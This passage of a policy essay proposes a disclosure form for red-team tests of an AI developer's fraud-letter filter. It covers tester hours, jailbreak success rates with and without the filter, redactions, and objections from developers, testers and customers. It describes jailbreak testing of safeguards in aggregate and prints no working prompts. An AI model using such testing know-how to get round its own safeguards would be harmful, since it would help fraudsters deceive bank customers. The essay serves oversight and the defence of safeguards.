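| Threat | People with little technical skill who want letters from a fake bank | Public |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, a filter on answers and account bans; on 1 October, staff checked that the filter was running on all chat traffic | Public |
| How the filter works in detail | Training data and the score at which it blocks an answer | Regulators |
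| Testers | Ten specialists from a named outside firm, with a bonus for each success and no shares in Alder | Public |
| Access | Ordinary accounts and a description of the filter; Alder recorded bans but did not enforce them | Public |
| Hours | 20 per tester, 200 in total | Public |
| Success rate | 31 of 50 tasks, or 62% (95% interval: 48% to 74%); no universal jailbreak | Public |
| Progress | 9 tasks after one hour per tester, 22 after five hours, 31 after 20 | Public |
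| Success with the filter off | 44 of 50 tasks, or 88% | Public |
| Tasks and scoring rules | Three typical tasks | Public |
| | All 50 tasks and the full scoring rules | Vetted researchers |
| Successful prompts | Complete transcripts | Regulators |
| False refusals | 80 of 10,000 genuine bank letters, or 0.8% (95% interval: 0.6% to 1.0%) | Public |
| Tests left out | One earlier round, on a version that Alder did not release | Public |
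| Redactions | Testing firm states that they do not affect its conclusions | Public |
| Repairs and retest | Known jailbreaks fixed within 48 hours; next test by 1 April 2027, or sooner if the filter changes | Public |

A bank could learn from this that the filter helps, since the success rate was 88% without it, but that a fraudster with a few free hours has a good chance of getting a letter. There were nine successes in the first hour alone. If Alder had published only the 97% from its own staff's test, the bank would probably have reached a very different conclusion.

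The interval of 48% to 74% accounts for chance in the selection of the 50 tasks but not for the choice of testers. Ten better testers might have succeeded on 45 tasks. If different testers later get a lower rate, that would not be enough to show that the filter has improved. Using some of the same testers in the next round would make the comparison fairer.

Alder includes the check that the filter was running because a test can't detect a gap like the one in Anthropic's biology filters. The entry on access matters because, if Alder didn't enforce bans, the published rate may overstate the danger. Alder could measure the effect of bans separately, as the hypothetical developer in the example safety case does.

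The form would need to change for other threats and models. For biological weapons, the developer would need to redact the public examples heavily and might give the full set of tasks only to a government testing body, but it could still publish the hours and success rate. For an open-weight model, the most useful result would be what an altered copy can do and how much the alteration cost.

### Who would object

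Developers would probably object most to publishing the success rate of attacks. One company's 62% after 200 hours of testing could look worse than another's 20% after ten, even if the first company's safeguards were better. Printing the hours beside the rate helps careful readers, but newspapers and advertisements may leave them out. For a ranking, it is better to have one tester attack every product under the same conditions, as FAR.AI did with the four models it tested.

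Some companies would also argue that the methods are too immature for a standard. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) made a similar argument about NIST's first draft, asking NIST to recognise the limits of current measurements of misuse risk and to label practices as "aspirational" where no technical guidance exists yet. This is a good argument against a legal pass mark, such as 10%. It is a weaker argument against a duty to report what happened in a test, for example that ten people obtained 31 letters in 200 hours, because that is a fact even if the methods are immature.

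Smaller developers would worry about the cost. At $150 an hour, 200 hours of testing costs $30,000, not including the work of setting the tasks and writing the report. That is trivial for OpenAI or Google but could be a serious expense for a start-up, particularly if it had to repeat the test for several threats and products. A standard could exempt small companies, as most of California's rules do, or let them share a test when they offer the same model with the same safeguards.

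Testers would have different complaints. Alder's form lets the developer choose the testing firm and remove text from the report. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe non-disclosure agreements that stop researchers from publishing vulnerabilities, and companies with an incentive to play down the severity of what researchers find. As head of FAR.AI, which tests models for developers before release, Gleave has both direct experience and an interest in better terms. A testing firm that follows the AEF-1 standard would at least have its own disclosure policy, but a contract could still limit what it publishes.

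*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends giving developers only narrow rights to redact and leaving editorial control with the evaluators, who would explain whether any redaction affects their conclusions. Developers would also publish which of the evaluators' recommendations they intend to adopt, and report on their progress. Such terms are realistic, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR non-public information for a report that it could publish without their approval. But the proposal acknowledges that extra demands may make companies less willing to take part voluntarily. A strict voluntary standard could produce excellent reports from a few companies and none from the rest.

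NIST's draft recommends that developers offer researchers a safe harbour and consider giving vetted researchers access to models with fewer safeguards. With both, researchers could check Alder's results themselves. Independent researchers might object to the vetting, especially if developers did it and could exclude their critics. It would be better for a university consortium or a regulator to do the vetting.

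Customers could reasonably object if a standard also required developers to estimate real misuse from random samples of conversations. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their employers, and a reviewer looking for fraud would read some of those messages. Automated screening could reduce this intrusion, but it would miss some cases, which is the problem random sampling is meant to solve. The minimal form of the standard therefore leaves the estimate out, although a developer that already reviews samples could publish its results with little further loss of privacy.

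A disclosure standard could require developers and testing firms to keep successful jailbreak prompts for several years and produce them on request, rather than send them all to the regulator. This would be safer, because a central collection of working jailbreaks for every major model would attract hackers. An agency with few specialists, such as the EU's AI Office, might also not be able to make much use of the collection.
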